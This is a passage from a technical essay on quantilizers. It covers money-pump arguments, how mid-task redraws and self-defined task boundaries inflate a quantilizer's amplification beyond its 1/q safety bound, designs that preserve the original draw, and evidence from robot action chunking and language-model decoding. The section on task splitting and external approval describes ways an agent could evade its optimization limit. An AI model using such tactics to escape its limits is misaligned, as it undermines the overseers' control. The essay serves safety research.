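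In 1997 Rabinowicz found a scheme that works even against a candidate with foresight. He had earlier argued that foresight was a sufficient defence, and for some time it seemed to be. In his scheme, the dean makes offers over three rounds and repeats any offer the candidate refuses. In the last round the candidate will accept whatever swap is on offer. Refusing an earlier offer would only leave them one swap further back in the circle, with a contract they like less. So they accept every time and pay \$60 in total for the contract they started with.

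This reasoning assumes that the candidate would go on trusting their own judgement even after a choice they considered irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the assumption by using problems in which the choice that foresight recommends ends the series of offers. In one such scheme from Gustafsson's later book, the dean first asks for a fee to leave the candidate's contract alone. If the candidate refuses, he will offer the associate professorship, and if they refuse that too, the assistant professorship. The candidate would accept the assistant professorship if it were offered, so they would take the associate professorship to avoid that outcome. They prefer the full professorship, even after the fee, to the associate professorship, so they pay at the start to keep a contract they already had.

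All of these schemes rely on a circle. Gustafsson constructs one that does not, for agents that violate the independence axiom, as a quantilizer's ranking of lotteries does. Suppose the agent holds an arrangement under which it carries out the plan worth 12 if a coin lands heads and the A plan worth 10 if it lands tails. At a cost rate of 0.5, the arrangement has a guaranteed value of 6. An exploiter offers to make the arrangement binding for a fee of 3. If the agent refuses and the coin lands tails, the exploiter offers to swap the plan worth 10 for the plan worth 12.

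If the agent considers only what is still open after tails, it will accept the swap, because the two plans on their own have guaranteed values of 0 and 2. It can foresee this, so refusing the first offer amounts to choosing with certainty the plan worth 12, which has a guaranteed value of 2. Paying leaves it with a guaranteed value of $6-3=3$, so it pays. It does so only because it foresees the swap, and it loses the fee whichever way the coin lands, even though it could have kept the arrangement for free by refusing both offers.

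Foresight limits the earlier commitment-and-release scheme. A sophisticated agent without the device has a guaranteed value of 6.5. If it knows that the exploiter will offer release for 1.4, it can avoid the A plan worth 10 and draw from the other three good plans, for a guaranteed value of 7.67. It would not pay for release from any of these three, so it will never buy the release, and it will pay at most 1.17 for the device, instead of the 1.75 it would pay if no release were on offer.

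### Paying to toss again

An exploiter can do much better against an agent that judges its drawn plan in isolation. Before the first action, each good plan alone has a guaranteed value of at most 2, while a new draw has a guaranteed value of 8.25. The agent will therefore pay 6 for a new draw, whichever plan it holds, as if Benjamin were charged for his second toss. After the new draw, it is in the same position and will pay another 6.

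Foresight saves the agent most of the money. If it knows there will be three offers, it refuses the first two, because it would pay at the third to replace whatever plan they gave it. But it still accepts the third, and so pays 6 for odds it already had. This is a sure loss, because even if it then draws the plan worth 12, it is left with 6, whereas any plan it could have drawn at first would have given it at least 10.

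Green's condition, that a mixture is never better than both of its parts, would prevent this exploitation. Under that condition, at least one of the plans in the draw is as good as the draw, so an agent that held this plan would refuse to pay for a new draw. The quantilizer's ranking violates the condition, which is also why it prefers a lottery. The designer can't remove the violation without removing the reason to randomize, so the agent has to avoid judging a drawn plan in isolation.

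### An agent that refuses release

A resolute agent carries out the plan it drew without a commitment device, doesn't pay for release and never buys a second toss, so none of these schemes makes money from it. What this proves is disputed. A money-pump argument is meant to show that certain preferences are irrational, and an agent might avoid the pump even though its preferences are irrational.

Gustafsson considers six accounts of how an agent could be resolute and rejects them all. On one account, the agent follows its plan even though it now prefers something else. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because an agent's preferences should already cover everything it cares about. On a second account, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences. He replies that if the agent must give up its original preferences to avoid exploitation, the argument against them has succeeded. On a third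 account, adopting a plan makes the agent unable to depart from it. Gustafsson says the agent then has an extra option, which the description of the problem should include and which could have drawbacks serious enough to make it unattractive.

Because a quantilizer's written utility doesn't cover everything that matters, the first objection has less force against it. The third objection describes the designer's position well. A designer can prevent a redraw before any exploiter appears, so nobody can charge the agent for one. Gustafsson could fairly answer that the agent then faces a different problem and its preferences are no more rational than before. The designer can accept this, since the aim was to stop the agent from paying.

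Rabinowicz also denies that a rational agent has to be resolute, but he doesn't think that being exploitable proves an agent irrational. In his example, someone has a 1/5 chance of waking up tomorrow, perhaps after brainwashing, with a confidence of only 1/2 in a claim that would then deserve 3/4. A bookmaker sells them two bets today. One costs 1 and pays 5 if the change happens. The other costs 15 and pays 20 if the claim is true, with a full refund if the change doesn't happen. If the change does happen, the bookmaker buys back the second bet for 10, which the person now considers a fair price.

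The person loses 1 in either case. Without the change, they lose the first bet. With it, they gain 4 on the first bet and lose 5 on the second. The fault lies in tomorrow's beliefs, since today's are reasonable. A quantilizer that expects to redraw with a fixed $q$ is in much the same position, because its first draw was sound and the later cut uses the wrong fraction. Rabinowicz notes that the comparison is limited because someone with circular preferences doesn't expect them to get worse. The quantilizer is closer to the believer here, since it can identify the later mistake in advance.

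A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that an agent could look at all the offers and choose the best path through them. This is a good objection to the dean's original scheme, which Gustafsson also finds unconvincing. In the later schemes, however, the agent can see every offer and remember every choice, but it still pays because it ignores its past choices when it decides what to do next. Memory therefore protects a quantilizer only if it uses that memory in its decisions, for instance by cutting at the remaining fraction of 0.3 after A instead of at 0.2.

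### A limit on the losses

We can bound an agent's average loss to an exploiter without knowing the exploiter's scheme. A complete plan includes a response to every offer, and money lost is a non-negative cost, so the quantilizer's cost guarantee covers these losses. An agent that draws one complete plan and keeps to it therefore loses, on average, at most $1/q$ times what the base policy would lose to the same exploiter. For example, if a human base policy would fall for a fraud one time in a hundred and lose 50 each time, its average loss is 0.50. With $q=0.1$, the quantilizer falls for the fraud at most one time in ten, so its average loss is at most 5.

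This matters most when the exploiter uses bait, such as a fake investment with a higher estimated utility than any honest plan. A maximizer would hand over the 50 every time. The quantilizer may also rank the fake investment first, but can choose it at most ten times as often as a human would.

The base loss has to be the loss to the same exploiter making the same offers. If an exploiter defrauds only quantilizers, the designer can't work out the limit from records of what humans usually lose. The designer would need to know how often a human would accept the offers that the agent will meet. The limit also applies only to the average loss, so the agent can still lose 50 in a single run.

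A human would lose 50 on average to a hundred separate frauds of this kind, while an agent that keeps to one complete plan for all of them can lose 500 on average. Redrawing the plan during a single fraud is worse. After three cuts, the limit on the average loss is $0.50/0.1^3=500$, which rules out nothing because the fraud never takes more than 50.

The danger is greatest when a fraud takes several steps. Suppose the victim has to reply to a message and then send money, and a human would take each step 10% of the time. A human would complete both steps 1% of the time, and a quantilizer that keeps its draw would complete them at most 10% of the time. If it quantilizes again after the reply, that limit rises to 100%. An exploiter who can make the agent quantilize again, perhaps by interrupting it with a new offer, can therefore raise the limit tenfold with each interruption without selling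 it anything.

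## Building an agent that keeps to its draw

An interruption can raise a quantilizer's amplification only if the agent responds by making a new cut. A designer therefore needs a mechanism that keeps the odds the same however often the agent stops and starts, and the simplest is to save the plan.

### Saving the plan or its seed

The agent draws a complete plan before its first action, stores it, and then only looks up the next action at each step. Anyone can inspect the plan before the agent begins. Under the definition in *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009), a decision that nobody can modify later is automatically time-consistent, because the original policy is the only one left to choose.

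Storing a random seed takes less space than storing a plan. A program generates its random draws from the seed, so the same seed and the same procedure always give the same plan. But to recover its plan, the agent must apply the seed to the original set of plans. In the twenty-plan example with four good plans, suppose the seed is a number between 0 and 1. The plans worth 12, 11 and 10 under A and the plan worth 10 under B each get a quarter of this range, in that order. A seed of 0.6 then selects the A plan worth 10. If the agent takes action A, cuts again at 0.2 and applies the same seed to the two plans it keeps, it gets the plan worth 11 instead.

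Reusing the seed this way is even worse than drawing a new one. Every seed below 0.75 leads to A, where two thirds of those seeds select the plan worth 12. Every seed above 0.75 leads to B and then to a worthless plan. The agent's expected utility is 8.75, compared with 9.875 for an agent that redraws with a new seed, and its amplification is 10, compared with 7.5.

In a random world, a stored plan has to cover every situation the agent might meet. Thirty situations with two actions each allow more than a billion policies. The plan also has no instructions for a situation that the agent's model of the world left out, such as a road that isn't on the map.

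An agent that loses its memory partway through can safely imitate the base distribution for the rest of the task, because imitation adds no amplification. But this lowers its expected utility, which would fall from 10.75 to about 2.7 if the agent always lost its memory after the first action.

### Keeping the utility threshold

Instead of a plan, the agent can store the utility threshold from its first cut. Write $h$ for the actions it has taken so far and $r(h)$ for the remaining fraction at that point, which is $q$ at the start. The agent chooses its next action $x$ with probability

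$$\pi(x\mid h)=p(x\mid h)\,\frac{r(hx)}{r(h)}.$$

The agent calculates the probability of an action $x$ by multiplying its base probability by the remaining fraction after the action, $r(hx)$, divided by the remaining fraction before it, $r(h)$. These probabilities add up to 1 because $r(h)$ is the average of the fractions $r(hx)$, weighted by the base probabilities of the actions.

To see that the rule reproduces the original odds, multiply the probabilities of all the actions in a plan $a=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$:

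$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i\mid x_1\dots x_{i-1})\,\frac{r(x_1\dots x_i)}{r(x_1\dots x_{i-1})}=p(a)\,\frac{r(a)}{q}.$$

Each fraction except the first and the last appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. Only plan $a$ is left at the end, so $r(a)$ is that plan's share of the first cut. The product therefore equals the probability that the first draw gave plan $a$.

In the twenty-plan example, the agent takes A with probability $0.5\times 0.3/0.2=0.75$. After A, each good plan has a base probability of 0.1 and a fraction of 1, so the agent chooses it with probability $0.1\times 1/0.3=1/3$. Overall, it completes each good A plan with probability 1/4, as it should. After B, the agent chooses the one good plan with probability $0.1\times 1/0.1=1$.

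The agent stores the threshold, the share of tied plans that the first cut accepted, and any utility it has already collected. It doesn't have to remember which plan it drew, or even draw a complete plan.

The formula is known in probability theory as a *Doob h-transform*. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves it for language models that must produce text in a fixed format, where the chance of finishing in the correct format replaces the remaining fraction. *Scalable Soft Optimization* proposes the same rule for an agent that learns by trial and error, but replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve because weights of zero can cause problems for learning algorithms. The curve gives each plan a fixed positive weight, as Luce's axiom requires, so a redraw would not change the odds. The drawback is that the agent sometimes carries out a plan below the threshold.

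A simpler rule, which forbids only those actions after which no good plan is left, can make some good plans more likely than they were in the original distribution and others less likely. Programs that control the format of a language model's output commonly work this way. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with 17 valid texts to which the model assigns equal probability. Blocking invalid continuations one step at a time makes some of these texts more likely than others, because it doesn't account for how many valid texts each step leaves open.

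The simpler rule would cause the same problem for the quantilizer. Good plans exist after both A and B, so the rule forbids neither, and the agent takes each with probability 1/2. It therefore completes the single good B plan with probability 1/2, an amplification of 10. The agent keeps its threshold and never completes a worthless plan, but the $1/q$ guarantee no longer holds.

### Working out the remaining fraction

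The threshold rule needs a probability that may be hard to compute. According to *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024), calculating the exact chance that a language model's output will meet a requirement is intractable, even for a requirement as simple as ending a sentence with the word "dog". *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) instead estimates this chance by simulating a continuation for each of the most likely next words, and then adjusts those words' probabilities.

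Small errors in such estimates can compound. Suppose each estimate of the remaining fraction is within 10% of the true value. An action's probability can then be too high by a factor of $1.1/0.9\approx 1.22$ at each step. Over ten steps, this could raise the limit on amplification from 5 to about 37.

A quantilizer can avoid the calculation by sampling. At each step, it draws complete continuations from the base distribution until one meets the threshold, takes that continuation's first action, and discards the rest. The accepted continuation follows the original conditional distribution exactly, so no error builds up. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) notes that the average number of attempts is one divided by the chance of success. That chance may be tiny for some output formats, but for a quantilizer it starts at $q$, so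 $q=0.2$ takes five attempts on average.

Later steps take no longer on average. After A, the agent needs $1/0.3\approx 3.3$ attempts, and after B it needs 10. Since it takes A three times as often as B, the average is again 5. In general, the average number of attempts after the first action is

$$\sum_x \frac{\pi_1(x)}{r(x)}=\sum_x\frac{p_1(x)}{q}\le\frac1q,$$

where the sums cover the actions that the agent might take. The method does require a base distribution that the agent can sample from partway through a task, and a utility estimate for each complete continuation. An agent that can only judge its next action has neither the threshold nor the samples.

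### A quantile level that changes with luck

The agent in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) also stores a number that changes from step to step. It maximizes a chosen quantile of its total reward, such as the median. Li, Zhong and Brandeau show that the agent needs to know only its current state and this number, a quantile level that summarizes everything that has happened so far. They apply the method to deciding when to start HIV treatment.

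The earlier quiz contestant, who wants the highest possible median prize, is an example of how the level changes. The contestant is eliminated in the first round 30% of the time, which makes up 30 of the 50 percentage points below the median. The other 20 must come from the 70% of cases in which the contestant survives, so the level after surviving is $20/70\approx 0.29$. The gamble fails 40% of the time, so at this level it is worth 0, and the contestant takes the certain prize of 5, as planned.

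The probability-weighted average of the levels for the possible next states can be no higher than the current level. The quantilizer's remaining fractions obey a similar rule, but with the base probabilities of its own actions as the weights. Li and colleagues' agent is a quantile maximizer without a base distribution, so its level changes because of luck, not because of choices that it made more often than a human would.

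Their algorithm also needs more computation than the threshold rule. The agent's level when it reaches a state can't be known in advance, so the algorithm finds the best action for every state at every level. This takes polynomial time with bounded whole-number rewards, but with other rewards the calculations can become exponentially complicated. A quantilizer that keeps its threshold needs only the chance that the base distribution will meet it, and doesn't have to search for the best actions.

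### Solving for a policy once

Vanessa Kosoy's method is for the earlier case of a Markov decision process with an unseen penalty at each step, where the agent doesn't need to store anything about the past. Let $z_\pi(s)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later steps counting for less, and let $z_\sigma(s)$ be the same share for the trusted policy $\sigma$. A policy is *quantilal* if it maximizes

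$$\sum_s z_\pi(s)R(s)-\eta\,\max_s\frac{z_\pi(s)}{z_\sigma(s)},$$

where $R(s)$ is the reward in state $s$ and $\eta$ is the cost rate. This is the guaranteed value again, but with amplification measured for states instead of complete plans.

Kosoy proved that there is always a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state and the time. If the discounting is geometric, so that each step counts for a fixed proportion of the one before, there is also a *stationary* one, which depends only on the state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random.

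Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, shows how to find such a policy exactly in polynomial time by solving a linear program. The unknowns are the guaranteed value and the share of time that the agent spends taking each action in each state. The constraints ensure that these shares are consistent with how the agent can move between states, that the agent never visits a state that the trusted policy doesn't visit, and that it gets at least the guaranteed value whichever single state is penalized. Dividing each action's share by the total for its state gives the probability that the policy takes that action there.

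An agent can follow a stationary policy without memory. After any interruption, it draws its next action using the probabilities the policy gives for its current state. But this works only as long as the agent keeps the same policy. Kosoy points out that a quantilal policy, unlike an ordinary optimal one, depends on where the agent starts, because the worst penalty also depends on the starting state. If the agent solves the problem again from a later state, it may therefore get a different policy.

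This happened in the twenty-plan example at a cost rate of 0.2, where an agent that solved the game again after A dropped the plan worth 10. The example fits Kosoy's setting if each completed plan is a final state where the agent stays, and if discounting is so slight that nearly all the weight falls on these final states.

The same effect occurs in problems with an ordinary constraint, such as a limit on fuel use. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) discusses a 1996 example by Haviv in which the best policy from the start is no longer the best at a state it leads to. As a simpler example, suppose a firm lets its van drivers use an average of at most one litre of reserve fuel per trip. Half of all trips include a steep hill, which takes two litres to climb, and the others need no reserve fuel. Drivers can climb the hill every time and stay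 within the limit. But a driver who planned again at the foot of the hill, with the same average limit of one litre, could climb it only half of the time.

Chong and colleagues repair the principle by changing the limit at later states, here to two litres at the hill and none elsewhere. In *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015), the agent similarly passes a "risk-to-go" forward, which resolves Haviv's example. Tercan and Ozay add in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) that a separate policy for each starting state would be impractical in large problems.

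Kosoy's guarantee also depends on what counts as a state. If two actions are harmful only in combination, the state has to record whether the agent has already taken one of them. A designer who doesn't know which combinations are harmful would have to record everything, and the number of states would soon be too large.

### Passing on a target

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research leads a project on agents that aim for a target instead of a maximum. In *Aspiration-based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, a household robot has to buy a certain number of apples on average. It can walk to the market, stay at home, or take public transport, which gets there in time with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy three or six apples.

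Suppose the target is 2.5 apples and the robot takes public transport. Its average could then be anything from 2 to 4, and 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range. If the robot reaches the market, where the range is 3 to 6, it sets its new target a quarter of the way up the new range, at 3.75. It meets this target by buying three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. The overall average is $\tfrac23\times 3.75=2.5$.

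The robot stores only its current target. The algorithm always meets the original target on average if that target is feasible and the robot's model of the world is correct. But if the robot went back to its original target of 2.5 once at the market, it would buy three apples every time, the nearest it could get, and its overall average would be only 2. The agent therefore has to update the target it carries forward, just as it has to update the remaining fraction.

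Unlike the threshold rule, this method preserves only the expected utility, not the probability of each plan. Suppose the agent in the twenty-plan example aims for an expected utility of 10.75. After taking A, it can meet the target by choosing the plan worth 11 with probability 3/4 and the plan worth 10 otherwise. This has the same expected utility as the quantilizer, but an amplification of 15 instead of 5. If the agent instead picked one plan above the target and one below it at random, and then mixed those two, the plan worth 11 would still have an amplification of about 9.5.

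In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extend the method to several quantities at once, such as apples, oranges and money. The target becomes a set of acceptable averages, which generally shrinks as the task goes on. They say quantilization isn't a special case of their algorithm, but that changing how the agent passes on its target can produce similar behaviour with only one quantity. They also suggest favouring actions that stay close to a default policy, perhaps one learned from humans. This would bring back something like a base distribution, as a preference rather than a limit.

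For agents that learn to meet such targets, *Aspiration-based Q-learning* reports promising early results when the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options, but poor ones in more complex settings.

### Learning after the draw

An agent that never reconsiders can't use what it learns. Suppose the quantilizer has taken action A and then learns that the plan worth 12 is now worth nothing and that a plan that seemed worthless is worth 9. It can carry out the plan it drew, apply its existing threshold of 10 to the new utilities, or rank the open plans again and cut at the remaining fraction of 0.3.

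| Response to the news | Plans the agent may complete, by new utility | Average utility | Amplification, given the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the drawn plan | 11, 10 and 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Keep the threshold of 10 | 11 and 10 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| Keep the fraction of 0.3 | 11, 10 and 9 | 10 | 5 |

If no news arrives, keeping the threshold gives the same odds as keeping the fraction. Here the odds differ because the share of open plans that meet the threshold has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2. The agent had already chosen A more often than a human would, and it now concentrates its probability on fewer plans.

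An agent can safely rank its plans again at the remaining fraction any number of times. When this fraction is $r$, the agent has made its actions so far $r/q$ times as likely as they are under the base distribution. A new cut at $r$ multiplies this by at most $1/r$, so the product never exceeds $1/q$. If the agent instead keeps its threshold and a share $r'$ of the open plans now meets it, the limit is $r/(q\,r')$. News that lowers this share therefore takes an agent with a fixed threshold past the $1/q$ limit, while other news is harmless under either rule.

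Like a rule with fixed weights, the threshold rule fails if no open plan still meets the threshold. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) finds a related problem in a learner that looks for options above a satisfaction level. If the level is too high, the learner never settles on an option. The paper examines adjusting the level to what the learner observes. A quantilizer can also lower its threshold safely, as long as the share of open plans it accepts is at least the remaining fraction.

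So an agent can learn about the world and still keep its guarantee if it stores the remaining fraction. The guarantee then covers harm that depends on what the agent actually does, but not harm that depends on what it would have done in other circumstances, as in the earlier case of the thief who reads the courier's instructions.

### Who decides when to draw again?

Even a redraw with the right fraction can change the odds if the agent decides whether to redraw by looking at the plan it holds, because it then rejects some plans and keeps others. Suppose it draws once more from the three good A plans only when it holds the one worth 10. The plans worth 12 and 11 then each have an overall probability of 1/3, and amplification rises from 5 to 6.67. If the agent instead keeps drawing until it gets the plan worth 12, it completes that plan with probability 3/4, and amplification rises to 15.

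A redraw is therefore safe only if the decision to redraw doesn't depend on the current draw. A designer could let the agent draw again at every step, or only after events on a fixed list, such as a closed bridge. Anyone else who can order a redraw should not know which plan the agent holds. This conflicts with letting people inspect and approve the plan, because an inspector who rejects every plan except the best one turns the quantilizer into a maximizer.

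Someone also has to decide when one task ends and the next begins. A new task normally comes with a new cut at the full fraction $q$, which is harmless when the tasks are separate. But an agent that divides one job into three tasks can reach an amplification of 125 at $q=0.2$, even if it keeps to its draw within each. The same can happen if it hands the rest of a job to another quantilizer, or restarts after a crash with its original settings. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) emphasizes that whether a plan counts as consistent depends on which later problems one compares it with. An agent that may define its own tasks can therefore always define them so that its plan counts as consistent.

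Some evidence, such as tests that rule out hidden harm in the remaining plans, can justify giving the agent a new allowance. But the agent's written utility is a poor guide to this decision. After A, a new cut at 0.2 raises expected utility whether or not anyone has run the tests, so an agent that went by utility would always approve it. The designer chose a quantilizer because the written utility might omit something important, which is also a reason to have someone outside the agent judge the evidence.

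## What has been measured when machines redraw their plans

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on a quantilizer that redraws partway through a task. The closest evidence comes from robots that sample their next few movements and then sample again before finishing them, and from language models that choose between continuations while writing an answer. At least one experiment has tested a quantilizer, but it did not apply the quantile cut a second time.

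### Quantilizers in three games

Carey trained quantilizers on three simulated games in 2019. In each game the agents received a flawed written reward, and Carey recorded a true score they never saw. In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line quickly, but the written reward was for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling, but the written reward was for leaning forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the written reward was the game's own score. The true score was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can earn points indefinitely.

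People supplied 901 recorded games of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. For each $q$, Carey kept the fraction $q$ of recordings with the highest written reward and trained a neural network to imitate them. In all three games, these quantilizers had better true scores than agents trained to maximize the written reward. Compared with a network that imitated all of the recordings, the quantilizers did somewhat worse in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In Hopper, $q=0.01$ did substantially better than that network, but larger fractions added little. A smaller $q$ raised the written reward in Mountain Car and Hopper but had no clear effect in Video Pinball.

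It is hard to judge any particular $q$ from these results. The paper gives the fractions as 0.125 to 0.5 in one place and as 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01 in another. The best 1% of recordings is also only about 38 games of Hopper, nine of Mountain Car and four of Video Pinball, which is very little to learn from. Video Pinball is the only one of the three where the unseen part of the score can never be positive, so the quantilizer's guarantee applies there, but the quantilizers did best in Hopper.

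Carey ranked whole games, but the networks chose one action at a time. This differs from redrawing because the agent never sets a new threshold. A network that was given the full history so far and imitated perfectly would take each action as often as the selected recordings do from that point, which is also how often an agent that keeps its original threshold would take it.

A network that sees only the current situation can change the odds without a second cut. Suppose the twenty plans consist of A or B followed by a number from 1 to 10, and the four good ones are A1, A2, A3 and B1. A quantilizer with $q=0.2$ completes A1 with probability 1/4. A network that forgets its first action would learn to choose A with probability 3/4 and the number 1 with probability 1/2, so it would complete A1 with probability 3/8. Its amplification would be 7.5, the same as with the redraw in the earlier example.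 In Hopper, Carey's networks also carried out the average of the movements they predicted instead of drawing one at random. The experiments therefore test whether it helps to imitate the better recordings, and provide very little evidence about whether an agent should keep to its draw.

### Robots that sample again

Many recent robots learn from human demonstrations to produce a *chunk*, a short sequence of future actions, instead of one action at a time. The robot samples a chunk, carries out some or all of it, and samples another. It resembles a quantilizer with $q=1$ in that it makes no quantile cut, so sampling again should not change the odds of any complete plan, as long as each new sample takes the robot's past into account.

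A robot's new plan often doesn't continue its previous one, because these robots usually see little or none of their own history. *Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot trained on demonstrations by left-handed and right-handed people. Each person is consistent, but a robot that samples a new chunk of actions at every moment may keep switching hands. Liu, Hamid and colleagues measured how much this hurts performance on Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, while adding different amounts of noise to the robot's movements.

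| Method | Success without noise | Success at noise level 1.0 | Success at noise level 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out each chunk before sampling again | 64.0% | 26.9% | 13.0% |
| Sample again at every step | 48.9% | 38.3% | 29.5% |
| Sample again at every step with Bidirectional Decoding | 54.4% | 45.3% | 31.7% |

Without noise, sampling again at every step lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points. At the highest noise level, it more than doubles the success rate, because the robot can correct its errors. This matches the example of the courier, who had no reason to choose again until the bridge was shut.

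Liu and colleagues isolated the role of memory in a simpler test. A demonstrator walks along a line of eleven positions and pauses for a fixed time in the middle. An imitator that sees only its current position can't tell how long it has waited, but one that commits to a chunk of ten actions can include the whole pause. Without noise, the imitator with ten-action chunks reproduced the demonstrator's pauses exactly. The best chunk length was five when 20% of forward moves failed, and when 40% failed, it was best to choose again after every action.

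### Staying close to the earlier sample

Bidirectional Decoding keeps the benefits of frequent sampling by comparing new samples with the old plan. At each step it draws a batch of chunks, 16 by default, and measures how far each one is from the chunk chosen at the previous step:

$$L_B=\sum_{\tau=0}^{l-1}\rho^{\tau}\,\bigl\|a^{\text{new}}_{t+\tau}-a^{\text{old}}_{t+\tau}\bigr\|.$$

The sum runs over the steps that both chunks cover, and the factor $\rho$ makes distant steps count for less. The method then adds a second score to this distance and picks a chunk with a low total. The second score favours chunks that look more like the output of a well-trained policy than that of a poorly trained one. Across seven simulated tasks, the method improved on plain resampling by a relative 32%. Some of the gain may come from the second score. On Push-T without noise, the method recovered only about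 a third of what resampling had lost.

A more recent method, *real-time chunking*, is for robots that have to keep moving while a large model computes the next chunk. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of a robot whose current chunk goes above an obstacle while the next one goes below it. Switching halfway causes a violent jerk, and averaging the two chunks can steer the robot badly even though each chunk is fine by itself. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes the same problem, in which both chunks are valid continuations of the same past but the robot never learned to switch between them.

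Real-time chunking generates the next chunk of actions much as a program fills in the missing parts of a picture. It keeps unchanged the actions that the robot will carry out before the new chunk is ready. Where the two chunks overlap after that, it pulls the new actions towards the old ones, with a strength that falls off exponentially. Only the actions beyond the end of the old chunk are unconstrained.

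On 12 fast-moving simulated tasks, with 2,048 attempts per measurement, real-time chunking handled delays better than the alternatives and did better when it sampled more often. Averaging the chunks did poorly even without delay. Black and colleagues then ran 480 trials on six physical tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and making a bed. Real-time chunking completed tasks at the highest average rate at every delay, and its advantage over pausing between chunks was statistically significant when they added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay. With those added delays, averaging made the arms shake so much that they triggered their protective stop.

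So frequent resampling needn't do much harm if each new sample largely agrees with the last. A quantilizer also needs to preserve the odds of its original draw. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes real-time chunking as encouraging partial agreement with earlier actions, but partial agreement doesn't preserve those odds. If the agent in the twenty-plan example tossed a coin after its first action to decide whether to keep its plan or make a new cut at 0.2, its amplification would still be 6.25. Choosing the new sample closest to the old plan can fail completely. If the agent holds the A plan worth 10, the new cut excludes that plan, so no number of samples from the cut will recover it.

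Another approach is to sample again only when something has gone wrong. *Adaptive Online Replanning with Diffusion Models*, by Zhou, Du and colleagues, reports that frequent replanning can stop an agent from making steady progress toward any one goal. Their agent repeatedly estimates how plausible its current plan is, given what has happened. After a moderate drop in plausibility, it adds a little noise to the old plan and denoises it. After a large drop, it draws a new plan from scratch. In three simulated mazes, it averaged a normalized score of 159.4, compared with 119.5 for Diffuser, an earlier planner. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from the timing of replanning, because the paper describes Diffuser in one place as not replanning and in another as replanning at fixed intervals.

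A quantilizer couldn't safely use this trigger, because the trigger depends on the agent's current plan. The agent would instead have to draw again whenever it learned of a locked door, whether or not its plan went through that door.

### When is choosing again safe?

Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, give a theory of when a robot can carry out a chunk of actions without looking. They call a set of recordings *open-loop consistent* if replaying the recorded actions blindly leads to nearly the same situations as in the recordings. The largest difference in probability between the replays and the recordings is $\varepsilon$. It is small for recordings of someone stacking blocks on a steady table. Recordings of someone catching a ball have a large $\varepsilon$ because the person was reacting to what they saw.

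Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts for 99% of the one before, so the highest possible total is 100. With chunks of five actions and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, their theorem limits the loss from carrying out whole chunks to about 0.6. If the agent carries out only the first action and then chooses again, the limit is about 61. This doesn't show that choosing again is a hundred times worse, because they prove tightness only for the first limit. Under a different condition, which restricts how much the results of similar actions vary, choosing again is close to optimal, while carrying out whole chunks can be far from it.

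The agents in this theory maximize estimated value, so the limits concern lost reward, not changes in the odds. But one result is relevant to quantilizers. If the mismatch is small only on average, a learner may be unable to tell an action sequence that succeeded by luck from one that succeeds reliably. Carey's procedure has the same weakness because it ranks recorded games by outcome, and some of the best may have been lucky.

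Resampling also affects how widely an agent explores. Suppose a reward lies ten steps to the right, and an agent with no information about it guesses a direction at random. If it keeps its first guess, it reaches the reward in half of its attempts. If it guesses again at every step, it goes right ten times in a row only once in 1,024 attempts, and twenty times in a row about once in a million. The agent that guesses again ignores what its earlier steps imply about the plan it was following. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking Policies* (Li, 2026) reports a mild form of this effect in a simulated robot arm. Early in training, an arm that chose actions in chunks moved more coherently and covered a more diverse set of positions than one that chose each action separately.

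### Language models that choose block by block

The robots show what happens when an agent forgets its earlier sample, but language models are a better comparison for an agent that selects repeatedly. In *best-of-K*, a common way to improve a model's answers, the model writes $K$ complete answers and a scoring program picks the best. This resembles a single quantile cut. No answer can become more than $K$ times as likely as before, as with the optimizer that chose from a fresh list of plans.

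Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, also make this choice in stages. The model writes $K$ versions of the next block of text, a scorer predicts how good the finished answer will be after each one, and the model continues from the best. If the answer has $n$ blocks, its divergence from the original model is at most

$$n\left(\ln K-\frac{K-1}{K}\right),$$

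measured in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each. The limit grows in proportion to the number of blocks, while the limit on amplification grows much faster, as $K^n$.

In one experiment, a small language model was rewarded for writing long replies. Choosing among six versions of each block gave about the same length as choosing among 50 complete replies and took much less computation, which is a good reason for developers to prefer blocks. The limits on divergence are also close, at 2.88 nats for three blocks with $K=6$ and 2.93 nats for one choice among 50. But the blocks can make a particular reply up to $6^3=216$ times as likely as before, compared with 50 times for the single choice. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) likewise notes that choosing by blocks effectively scores an exponentially large number of complete answers.

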